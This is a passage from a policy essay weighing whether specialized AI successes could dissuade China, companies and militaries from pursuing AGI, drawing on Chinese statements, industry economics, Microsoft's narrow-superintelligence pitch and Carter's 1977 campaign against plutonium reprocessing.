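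They think the same of some specialized technology. The draft also covers solar cells and methods for finding drug targets. The commerce ministry says the whole revision is routine. The public comment period closed in mid-November.

Companies may close their models without an order from the state. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring a second approval before a model already approved for its own website can be downloaded, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek says it remains committed to open models. If it nevertheless keeps its best ones on its own servers for safety reasons, an observer using Chan's test could mistake that for a government decision to race.

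The tone of official statements has changed too, though mostly toward worry. In the July speech Xi mentioned "loss of control" of AI, his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In mid-November an article in Qiushi, the party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion.

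Such warnings suggest that Beijing's estimate of R, the expected loss from accidents in the rule for continuing or stopping, is rising. But a party theorist who believes in an intelligence explosion also believes that AI could become enormously powerful, which Chan's policymakers doubted in February. That belief tends to raise G and S as well, and it is not obvious which side of the rule grows faster.

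### What the founders say they are building

The heads of China's AI companies have been much more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, said the company was founded to find out what AGI ultimately is, and not only to make money. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after the mission of reaching AGI, which he has called "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat across China in the 1930s. Chan and ChinaTalk collected these remarks from interviews and speeches.

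Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, went furthest. In a speech in autumn 2025, he defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, treated its arrival as certain, and said that AI would then develop into a superintelligence able to improve itself. He had earlier argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

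Founders have reasons to exaggerate, since grand aims attract investors and young researchers. That explains Liang's remark less well than the others, because DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time and its parent company paid for everything. The companies' spending is also evidence of their aims. In early 2025 Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to computing over three years, which ChinaTalk notes is more than it had invested in the previous decade. By June 2026 Chinese developers were pushing further into models with a trillion parameters or more, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026).

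Not everyone in the industry is aiming for AGI. Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, has stepped back from building its own large models. Brookings finds that people at Chinese companies talk about AGI less than people at American ones, with Liang and Wu as exceptions, and describes competition over efficiency, adoption and robots. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community cares less about when AGI will arrive than about building useful things.

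Brookings and Tse may be describing the industry as a whole, while Chan may be describing the few people who run its strongest laboratories. These leaders matter more to a demonstrator because they decide whether anyone in China tries to build AGI. Some of them have recently become more ambitious. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but have not yet thought much about superintelligence. Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

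Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes in the DigiChina collection that China's five-year plan gives leading companies more say over the technical approach in state-funded projects. An official who cares only about applications may therefore end up funding AGI research, because the companies asked to deliver them think AGI is the best way to do so.

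### Agreement on uses, disagreement on means

China's government has believed for some time that most of AI's value lies in applications, and Xi said much the same to the Politburo in 2025. Someone making the case for specialized AI does not need to persuade Chinese officials that a system for finding tumours or managing a power grid is worth having.

China's government and AI companies would resist the claim that successful specialized AI makes general models unnecessary. The AI Plus targets include agents, which are general-purpose models that carry out tasks by themselves, and the premier's 2026 work report asked for faster adoption of them. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese companies put its general-purpose model into products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips partly to qualify for public-sector contracts, according to Charles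 Sun of Yale in the DigiChina collection. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the October draft would ban the export of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure and core government affairs. Officials would have little reason to propose that ban unless they had such agents or expected to have them soon.

The five-year plan calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel. An industry-specific model is often a general-purpose model that a company has trained further on, say, mining records, so a better general model also gives the mine a better tool. A planner who sees the mining model succeed therefore has reason to fund the general model it was built on.

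If "specialized is enough" means giving up language models and agents, Beijing would have to dismantle much of AI Plus, and a few more systems like AlphaFold would do little to make up for that. Beijing would give up far less by accepting the broader claim that tools are enough, because Aguirre's limit on training computation allows very strong general-purpose models and, as far as anyone can tell, the present targets for factories and hospitals don't require AGI. Anyone trying to persuade Chinese officials would therefore do better to show them a ministry or a steelworks running well on today's general-purpose models than protein structures. That would do little to change the minds of Liang or Wu, who already sell such models and want to build AGI.

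Beijing's current coolness towards AGI is also an unreliable basis for restraint. If Chan is right, it comes largely from doubt that AGI is near and that being first matters. Officials who doubt that general AI will soon do much more than current models already have a low G, and so a small benefit gap. Specialized successes can't shrink that gap much further, but general ones, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026, could widen it quickly.

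Chinese companies' habit of following American ones could help Tegmark, however. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, and American companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of training on the outputs of American models. If American companies stopped short of AGI, Chinese teams would lose both a proven approach to copy and some of their training material. They would probably slow down for a while, even if AlphaFold had not persuaded them that specialized AI was enough. How long the slowdown lasted would depend on whether Zhipu and others could make models that improve themselves.

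### Evidence that would separate the two

Officials who want general AI for its uses and officials who want it for its own sake will mostly do the same things. Both will fund large models, promote agents and worry about chips. The way to tell them apart is to look at cases where a specialized system would serve the use just as well.

Procurement could offer evidence of whether China's government values generality in itself. If a weather service replaced an accurate specialized forecasting model with a more expensive general model that forecast no better, that would suggest that its superiors do. It would be encouraging for anyone trying to persuade China that general AI is unnecessary if ministries kept buying specialized systems for jobs that general models could do, because the specialized ones were cheaper or easier to check.

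Research money with no application attached would be a more direct sign, and some already exists. Chan lists the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which studies brain-inspired approaches to AGI, a similar institute in Chongqing and a new AGI centre at a university in Hefei. These are local or university projects, and a few institutes would cost a rich province little. A national programme that had its own budget and defined general AI as human-level ability would be a much stronger sign, and would also settle the argument over translation.

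Concentrated computing power would be harder to explain as serving only specialized AI. AI Plus needs many chips to run models, but they can sit in ordinary data centres across the country. Training a single enormous model generally requires many chips in one place or under one control. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the five-year plan includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, in wording about as tentative as the half-sentence on general AI. If the state builds one and reserves it for a single training run, it will have paid for AI far more general than its manufacturers have asked for.

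## Why companies and other governments pay for generality

Few people say they want generality for its own sake, which would mean paying for it even if specialized systems did every known job equally well. Outside China, those who pay for general AI usually have more definite aims. Some want breadth, meaning one model for many uses, including uses nobody has planned. Some want power, or fear someone else's power. Some have the ambition to be the people who built it. In the rule for continuing or stopping, breadth affects the benefit gap, power affects S and ambition affects P, so a demonstration can change one without changing the others.

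### What breadth is worth

AlphaFold and most systems like it are research tools. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published their argument as *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

Erdil and Barnett start by noting that little past growth came from research. American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. By official estimates, private firms' research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, bringing the total to about a fifth of the growth. Investment in things like buildings and machines explains about half. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest.

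On these figures, a set of specialized tools that doubled the contribution of research would raise productivity growth from 1.9 to 2.3 percent a year. After twenty years, an hour's work would produce about 8 percent more than it otherwise would have. That gain is large, but Erdil and Barnett expect much more from automating labour in general. They estimate that 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent, while 10 percent more research raises it by little more than 1 percent.

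They concede that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they doubt that anyone would use it only for research. They list fourteen tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The rest involve work such as preparing tissue samples, running equipment and directing studies. A machine that could do all fourteen could do most other jobs too, and the American economy spends about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Companies would also earn more from automating those other jobs, because much of the value of a discovery goes to people who never paid for it.

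The best reply is that economic output is a poor measure of what people want from research. A cure for a common cancer would matter far more to patients than its effect on output per hour suggests. A government might also care less about total output than about a few fields, such as chips and cyber defence, and could fund specialized systems for those. Both points raise N. But people who expect cures from specialized AI often expect more of them from general AI, as Hassabis does, so G also rises and the gap narrows less than it would if only N rose.

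There is also disagreement about how soon broad automation would bring large economic gains. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher in 2060. "Weak links", tasks that people still do slowly, delay the gains by holding back everything that depends on them. A state that expected such a delay would have less reason to hurry towards general AI.

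But weak links are an even bigger problem for narrow tools. In Abram's *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, an interview from April 2026, Hassabis says that a drug takes about ten years to develop on average and that only about 10 percent of candidates get through all the clinical stages. A program that predicts a protein's shape in seconds removes only one of the delays.

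In the same interview, Hassabis says that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment and that nobody, including OpenAI, expected it to spread as it did. DeepMind had roughly equivalent systems at the time, he says, but its researchers were so aware of the flaws that they did not realize people would still want the systems for summarizing and brainstorming. If the people who built language models could not predict those uses, a planner could hardly have commissioned a specialized system for each of them.

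Tegmark could accept most of Erdil and Barnett's argument and still oppose AGI. They expect AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades, and they advise companies to build agents that can browse the internet and use office software. Very capable general-purpose models might do much of that without being AGI. Erdil and Barnett also expect waves of job losses that will change how the public sees AI, and a government that fears unemployment may not want automation on that scale. Their argument is harder to answer for someone who thinks narrow systems are enough, because even one medical scientist's job would take several such systems, plus a person to do whatever they could not.

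### What customers and investors pay for

Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). By the end of October its run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, was about $81 billion, and it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In November it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion, based on the offer price.

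OpenAI is doing less well. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and a fifth below what it had expected, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

The best-known specialized company, Isomorphic Labs, is much smaller. It had reached only preclinical trials by February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so it has no drug to sell. It raised $2.1 billion in one funding round and had raised about $5 billion by November. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about sixteen times as much. Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic wants more computing power, though less than a laboratory building AGI needs. Thrive Capital, the investment firm that led the $2.1 billion round, is also a large investor in OpenAI, so it evidently sees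 no need to choose between specialized and general AI.

The comparison is unfair to specialized AI. A drug company founded in 2021 would normally have nothing to sell yet, whereas a chatbot company can charge from the first day. Millions of researchers also use AlphaFold's predictions without paying, so its revenue is almost no guide to its value. Investors ignore benefits they cannot charge for, but a government should count those that reach its citizens, and so should value specialized AI for science more highly than the stock market does.

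Specialized AI earns more in advertising than in drug discovery. The systems that choose ads for Google and Meta help bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Both companies know how profitable narrow AI can be, and they still spend some of that revenue on general models. This is probably better evidence against the proposal than Isomorphic's small size, because Google and Meta already had successful specialized products.

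All this revenue comes from existing models, not from AGI. Customers who pay for Claude show demand for breadth, which companies could still meet under Aguirre's limits. The $900.9 billion is a bet on something larger, but it could pay off through more customers for today's kind of model as well as through AGI.

### Power

American officials mostly justify the race by citing national security and China. An executive order of January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it policy to maintain American dominance in AI, partly for national security and economic competitiveness. That March, Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, told the journalist Ezra Klein that American leadership was fundamental to national security because AGI would bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages. The AI Now Institute, a research group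 critical of the industry, calls the government under both Biden and Trump the "chief enabler" of the companies' race to AGI.

Writers outside government go further, and Lindsay (2025) collects examples in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AGI would provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, defence officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. In his last book, Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, predict that states will rush to be first.

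Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks they are wrong about how armies work. Machines can gather data and fire weapons, and AI can fill in missing information, but someone still has to set the goals and decide which risks are worth taking. He argues that automated warfare makes armies depend more on human judgement than before. He also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at approximately zero, which was easier to believe in 2025 than after the mathematical proofs of 2026. His argument about judgement does not depend on that estimate, and an official who accepted the argument would have a lower S.

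The American military already uses general-purpose models in war. Maven began in 2017 as a specialized Pentagon project to recognize objects in drone footage. By 2026 Palantir, a data-analysis company, was supplying a much broader system under that name, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude. In the first phase of the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February, Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as *Newsweek* reported in November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in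 the strike, according to The Next Web.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of that speed came from Claude and how much from Maven's older, narrower software. Foreign general staffs will still have noticed the number of targets, and they will find this demonstration more relevant to their work than anything in structural biology. Some may take Minab as a warning against relying on such systems, while others will conclude that they need better ones.

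Military interest in general AI has also continued despite an earlier disappointment. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI, partly out of worry about Japan. AI Now calls it a universally acknowledged failure and compares its promises to those now made about AGI. Officials are now trying again with far more money, this time out of worry about China.

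The pursuit of power also explains some spending on general AI that its wide range of uses does not. South Korea could get most of the everyday benefits of a general-purpose model by renting Claude or ChatGPT, but its government is funding a domestic one. It appears to want independence from foreign suppliers, and perhaps prestige, neither of which it would get from a free database of protein structures.

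### Ambition and status

The founders of the leading laboratories stated their goals long before they had customers. DeepMind's original mission was to solve artificial intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, as Hassabis recalled in a talk reported by the University of Cambridge. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it was already discussing human-level AI, and it described both the benefits and the dangers as hard to imagine. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

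These statements are also good advertising. AI Now traces the term AGI to 1997, when it was used to contrast with "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. It argues that companies later made the term central to their marketing because the promise that AGI is close keeps investment coming. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Even an unglamorous product could meet that definition if it made enough money.

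Hassabis is a clearer example of someone who wanted generality itself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in the most famous success of narrow AI at the time. Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, told Abram that it didn't satisfy him. Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses, so he thought something was wrong with the definition of intelligence behind it. Twenty years later, after AlphaGo had met the narrow goal of winning at Go, DeepMind kept generalizing. It removed everything specific to Go and built AlphaZero, which could learn several games from their rules alone.

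Lindsay describes the reasoning that makes this ambition so hard to satisfy, which is that if AGI could solve every other scientific problem, then building AGI is the only one that matters. Anyone who thinks this way will admire AlphaFold and see its success as another reason to build AGI, which could produce many more systems like it.

### Microsoft's domain-specific superintelligence

Some people in the industry do argue for narrower systems. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, made the fullest case in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and proposes AI built for particular problems, with limits on its autonomy. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that a series of systems,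 each superhuman in one domain, would be easier to control, and he hopes they would still deliver almost all the benefits. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, he says such models would pose "virtually no existential risk whatsoever" and gives designing molecules and improving battery storage as examples of their use.

His main evidence is that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, while doctors solved about 20 percent at best and ordered more expensive tests. But MAI-DxO works by directing general-purpose language models to make diagnoses, so its success does not show that a medical system can do without them.

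Suleyman also admits that companies building less safe superintelligence may move faster and work with fewer restrictions. He calls this a collective action problem and says that companies and governments will have to coordinate to solve it. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), however, read the announcement as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race. Microsoft had just renegotiated a contract that, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*, had barred it from pursuing frontier AI on its own.

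Microsoft has since built both specialized and general models. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a June speech, introduces seven models. Five are specialized, with two for images, two for speech and one for transcription. One writes code. The seventh, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model that Microsoft says matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a hard coding test. None of the seven is for medicine or energy, though Microsoft announced that it would develop a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The same day, Suleyman wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that Microsoft was building "a superintelligence lab" and expected computing power for the largest models to grow a thousandfold in three years.

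Microsoft had access to OpenAI's general models but still built its own, much as South Korea is doing. Suleyman's argument did not keep his own company out of general-purpose AI, although it may have influenced what the company built first.

### Hassabis's regret

Hassabis had said he preferred a slower route to AGI, with more AlphaFolds along the way, before he said so again at Stanford. He told *The Guardian* in 2025 that he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer. When Abram asked him about this, he said the careful route might have taken a decade or even two longer.

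He was describing the order of events he would have preferred, with AGI still the goal. He also sees advantages in how things turned out: progress is faster, the public can try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that developers' own tests miss. A demonstrator can quote him in support of the claim that narrow AI is enough for a decade or two, about as long as Tegmark asks the world to wait.

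### American critics of the race

In 2025, several American writers urged their country to stop fixating on AGI. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu warned in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley's obsession with AGI could leave the United States behind China, which was concentrating on using existing technology. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a similar case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. These critics want Washington to spread today's AI, including general-purpose models, through the economy and the armed forces. They still see a race with China but define winning it differently. An official they persuaded would spend less on reaching AGI first but would still want better general models than Beijing's.

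AI Now's objection goes deeper, because it doubts that the prize exists. It cites an early 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though general models have improved a great deal since then. AI Now also argues that warnings about extinction help the companies by making AI seem all-powerful and feeding the idea that America must keep it from China. If that is right, Tegmark's talk of a suicide race could raise a listener's S as well as R. Tegmark would answer that the danger is real and that keeping quiet would not make anyone safer.

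### Which motives a demonstration can reach

Of the reasons to pay for generality, breadth is the easiest to argue against, though AlphaFold is the wrong example to use. Buyers who pay for breadth compare products on their own work, and a cheaper, narrower product can win. Microsoft says that models it tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey's tasks beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. This is Microsoft's claim about its own product, but if many buyers found the same, they would have less reason to pay for the largest models. They would still need general-purpose models, because the tuned models started out as general ones, but they could do without the next, bigger model. That is roughly Aguirre's position.

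Tools like AlphaFold can't give companies or governments power, though narrow tools for defence might still lower S. Evidence that general models perform badly in war could also lower S, although armies usually respond to a weapon's failures by improving it.

Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for a specialized system, so such successes can bring status, but he kept pursuing AGI afterwards. Persuasion probably can't remove the kind of curiosity that Deep Blue left unsatisfied. But satisfying that curiosity is expensive, and the founders do not pay for it themselves. Anthropic needs customers to help cover its $900.9 billion of commitments, and most of those customers presumably want work done and do not care who reaches AGI first. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and that news of its stalled revenue lowered AI-related share prices. If customers decided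 that smaller models were good enough, the founders could lose much of their funding without changing their minds about AGI. The government would then have to decide whether national security justified replacing that funding.

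## Past attempts to talk rivals out of a technology by offering a safer substitute

Governments have tried to persuade others to give up a dangerous technology by pointing to a safer one that would do the same job. In 1977 the United States tried to talk its allies out of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, arguing that nuclear power did not need it, but its main allies continued. In 1978 it began helping research reactors switch from bomb-grade uranium to a kind that is much harder to turn into a weapon, and dozens of countries converted theirs.

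### Why countries wanted plutonium

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily enough to keep a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which doesn't sustain one. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which run on uranium enriched to 4 or 5 percent uranium-235. While such a reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which makes up about 1 percent of the used fuel.

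Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium in spent nuclear fuel from the radioactive waste around them. The plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel or into bombs, which need only a few kilograms each. Pochon (2026) points out in *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* that most countries that learned to reprocess did so at first to make weapons.

Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* how a breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it uses. The core is more than 20 percent fissile material, usually plutonium, and a blanket of uranium-238 surrounds it. Designers avoid water as a coolant because it slows neutrons, and a fast neutron that splits a plutonium atom releases more new neutrons than a slow one. The spare neutrons escape into the blanket and turn uranium there into plutonium. Operators can then reprocess the blanket to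 refuel the reactor, with some plutonium left over to start another. In principle, a breeder gets about a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of natural uranium as a conventional reactor.

In the early 1970s many planners thought they would need plutonium fuel, because they expected the number of reactors in the world to double every decade and good uranium ore to run out soon. After the oil embargo of 1973 the price of uranium jumped from $8 to $40 a pound.

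### Carter's offer

Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, recounts the reasoning of a Ford Foundation study group that he chaired. The group thought that, as with other minerals, higher prices would lead miners to find more uranium. As long as ore stayed reasonably cheap, enriching fresh uranium would cost less than extracting plutonium from used fuel, so the group saw no compelling reason to use plutonium before 2000. It also saw a large danger, because a single breeder reactor might hold several tonnes of plutonium, enough for about a thousand weapons. The group expected that an American decision to hold back would strongly influence other countries.

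Jimmy Carter heard the group's findings soon after he became president and gave the Japanese prime minister a copy of its report. On 7 April 1977 he announced that the United States would postpone commercial breeder reactors and defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely, because its nuclear industry could be "viable and economic" without reprocessing (Carter 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). He proposed guaranteed deliveries of American nuclear fuel to other countries and a joint international study of alternatives, and he kept the existing ban on exporting equipment for reprocessing or enrichment.

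American officials meant the announcement as an example to other countries. They had decided that their domestic programme would send a stronger signal than anything else they did, according to the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). If the country with the largest nuclear industry could prosper without plutonium, others might conclude that they could too.

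The sacrifice was fairly small, however. The one large commercial reprocessing plant under construction, at Barnwell in South Carolina, was already in serious economic and technical trouble. Five days before the 1976 election, President Ford had also called for a delay of up to three years, according to Frontline's *Presidential Actions*. An ally could reasonably suspect that the United States was giving up something it might never have finished.

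### Why France, Britain and Japan went on

In his statement, Carter acknowledged one of the best arguments against his position, which was that many countries saw nuclear power as their only real chance of depending less on foreign oil, while the United States had plenty of coal. France, which had very little oil, invested heavily in reprocessing after 1973, hoping to build a fleet of breeders that would permanently free it from dependence on foreign energy. Britain and France also expected to earn money by reprocessing other countries' fuel.

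*Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, lists further reasons why Carter failed to persuade the British and the French. American policy had changed suddenly, nobody had proved that existing reactors were the best choice for the future, and there was long-standing distrust of American economic motives. The British and French also believed that their own well-guarded plants were the best safeguard against the spread of weapons, since other countries could send fuel to them instead of building their own. Both already had nuclear weapons, so Carter was asking them to abandon an industry because of what other countries might do with the technology.

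Japan was the hardest case, because the United States had leverage there. Under an earlier agreement, Japan could not freely reprocess American-supplied fuel, and a new plant at Tokai Mura was nearly ready to do so. Prime Minister Fukuda called nuclear energy a matter of life and death for his country. Officials in Washington worried that Japanese voters saw American opposition as a denial of their right to energy. Carter accepted that he could not impose his will on Japan, and in September 1977 he agreed to a compromise that let the plant open.

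During the Tokai Mura talks, Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese nuclear executive and government adviser, conceded that plutonium was not an economic fuel at the time and that Japan neither needed nor could achieve its commercial use soon. He accepted Carter's claim about the present, but still wanted Japan to keep working on plutonium so that it would own the technology if circumstances changed. He also wanted Japan to belong to the small group allowed to have it, which he proposed limiting to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. Several governments now take a similar position on general AI.

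### A study by 66 countries

The joint study Carter had proposed began in October 1977 as the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Skjoldebrand, an International Atomic Energy Agency official who coordinated the agency's technical work, describes it in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. The study started with 40 countries and ended with 66. Eight working groups held 134 meetings, and the agency reproduced about 25,000 pages of their material. Governments agreed in advance that the study would be a technical analysis, not a negotiation, and that its results would not commit them to anything.

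Countries volunteered to chair the groups, and those with the strongest interest in plutonium ended up running the groups that assessed it. Japan and Britain chaired the group on reprocessing and plutonium, while Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union chaired the one on breeders. The United States shared the chair of the group on alternative fuel cycles with South Korea and Romania.

*INFCE Status Report*, an internal American assessment from November 1979, three months before the final conference, described what officials working on the study expected to gain and lose from it.

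| Gains for the United States | Losses for the United States |
|---|---|
| an admission that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors saves little money | grossly exaggerated forecasts of nuclear growth |
| less emphasis on developing countries' need for reprocessing and breeders | a serious underestimate of future uranium supplies |
| agreement that countries can dispose of used fuel, and that reprocessing doesn't make this easier | a strong economic case for breeders |
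| agreement to lower the enrichment of research reactor fuel | little weight on the dangers of plutonium, so that all fuel cycles looked almost equally risky |
| | vague institutional measures and inspections accepted as an adequate answer |

Carter's case against breeder reactors depended on uranium staying plentiful, but the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation assumed fast growth in nuclear power and scarce uranium, which together made breeders look like a sensible investment. Its final conference, in February 1980, issued no policy recommendations. It also did not rank the fuel cycles by how easily a country could use them to make weapons, which was what the Americans had most wanted.

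The disagreement over plutonium was about uranium prices and electricity demand decades ahead. Everybody already knew in 1977 that reactors ran well without plutonium, so demonstrating it could not settle the matter. A joint American and Chinese study of whether specialized AI is enough would face the same difficulty, because the answer depends on how useful general AI will be in ten years. Such a study might still lead to some practical change. The agreement on research reactors was a small part of the evaluation, but it changed far more in practice than the argument about plutonium did.

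### Carter was mostly right, and it took decades to matter

By 2010 the world had about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that planners had projected in the early 1970s, and uranium had turned out to be abundant. Cochran and colleagues conclude that four assumptions behind breeder reactors were wrong: that uranium was scarce, that breeders would soon compete with light-water reactors on cost, that they could be as safe and reliable, and that governments could manage the risk of nuclear weapons.

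Breeder reactors were also far from paying for themselves. Building one would cost at least 25 percent more than building a light-water reactor, or roughly $1,000 more per kilowatt of capacity. If financing costs 10 percent a year and the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, that adds about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Uranium at $130 a kilogram adds only about 0.3 cents. Leaving aside other fuel costs, uranium would have to reach more than four times that price, or well over $500 a kilogram, before the saving covered the extra construction cost. Outside two brief periods, it had cost less than $50 a kilogram.

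The breeder projects went badly. France's large breeder, Superphénix, cost about $14 billion and closed after little more than a decade. Keeny calls it a dramatic failure, but Pochon, who spent his career at the French atomic energy commission, blames the closure mainly on a coalition deal with the Green Party. Japan's Monju reactor ran for about 250 days in more than twenty years before the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it.

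Reprocessing continued after the plan for breeder reactors ended, and without breeders to use it, the separated plutonium piled up, as a member of Carter's National Security Council staff had warned. At the start of 2025, France had declared 99.5 tonnes of civilian plutonium and Japan owned 44.4 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Britain stopped reprocessing used fuel from its modern reactors in 2018. In January 2025 it announced that it would immobilize its plutonium, about 140 tonnes including foreign-owned material, for burial. An opponent of new American reprocessing plants wrote in Scientific American that nobody had wanted the British plutonium as fuel.

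France is now the only country that systematically reprocesses its used fuel. Japan began building a large plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and has moved back its completion date 27 times. The local governor says completion "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Russia runs two large breeders, and China is building reprocessing plants and breeders. India's prototype breeder sustained its first chain reaction in April 2026, more than fifteen years late and at over twice the planned cost, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

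The United States did not keep to the example it had set for other countries. President Reagan lifted Carter's policy against reprocessing in the early 1980s, and in 1988 his administration gave Japan general permission in advance to reprocess American-supplied fuel. American companies still showed no interest in reprocessing, because fresh uranium was cheaper. In May 2025, President Trump issued an order in favour of reprocessing. His administration also wants to send 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium to power reactors, according to CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*.

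Carter's policy had some effect. Frontline credits American pressure with changing several decisions abroad and encouraging opponents of reprocessing in other countries. But cheap uranium and failing reactors probably did more than any American argument to stop the spread of breeders, and some breeder programs continued anyway. Keeny blames their survival on subsidies, institutional inertia and a fixation on the breeder as the "holy grail" of nuclear technology. He led the study behind Carter's policy, so he is hardly neutral, but Japan's 27 delays are consistent with his explanation.

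Carter's attempt to talk other countries out of breeder reactors is the closest precedent for using specialized AI to discourage general AI, but he had the easier task. His substitute supplied the same electricity as breeders. Breeders also disappointed their backers year after year, so people who doubted Carter in 1977 had good reason to agree with him by 1997. General AI models have instead kept improving, and anyone who thought in 2024 that specialized systems would be enough for mathematics had reason to doubt it a year later.

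### Research reactors

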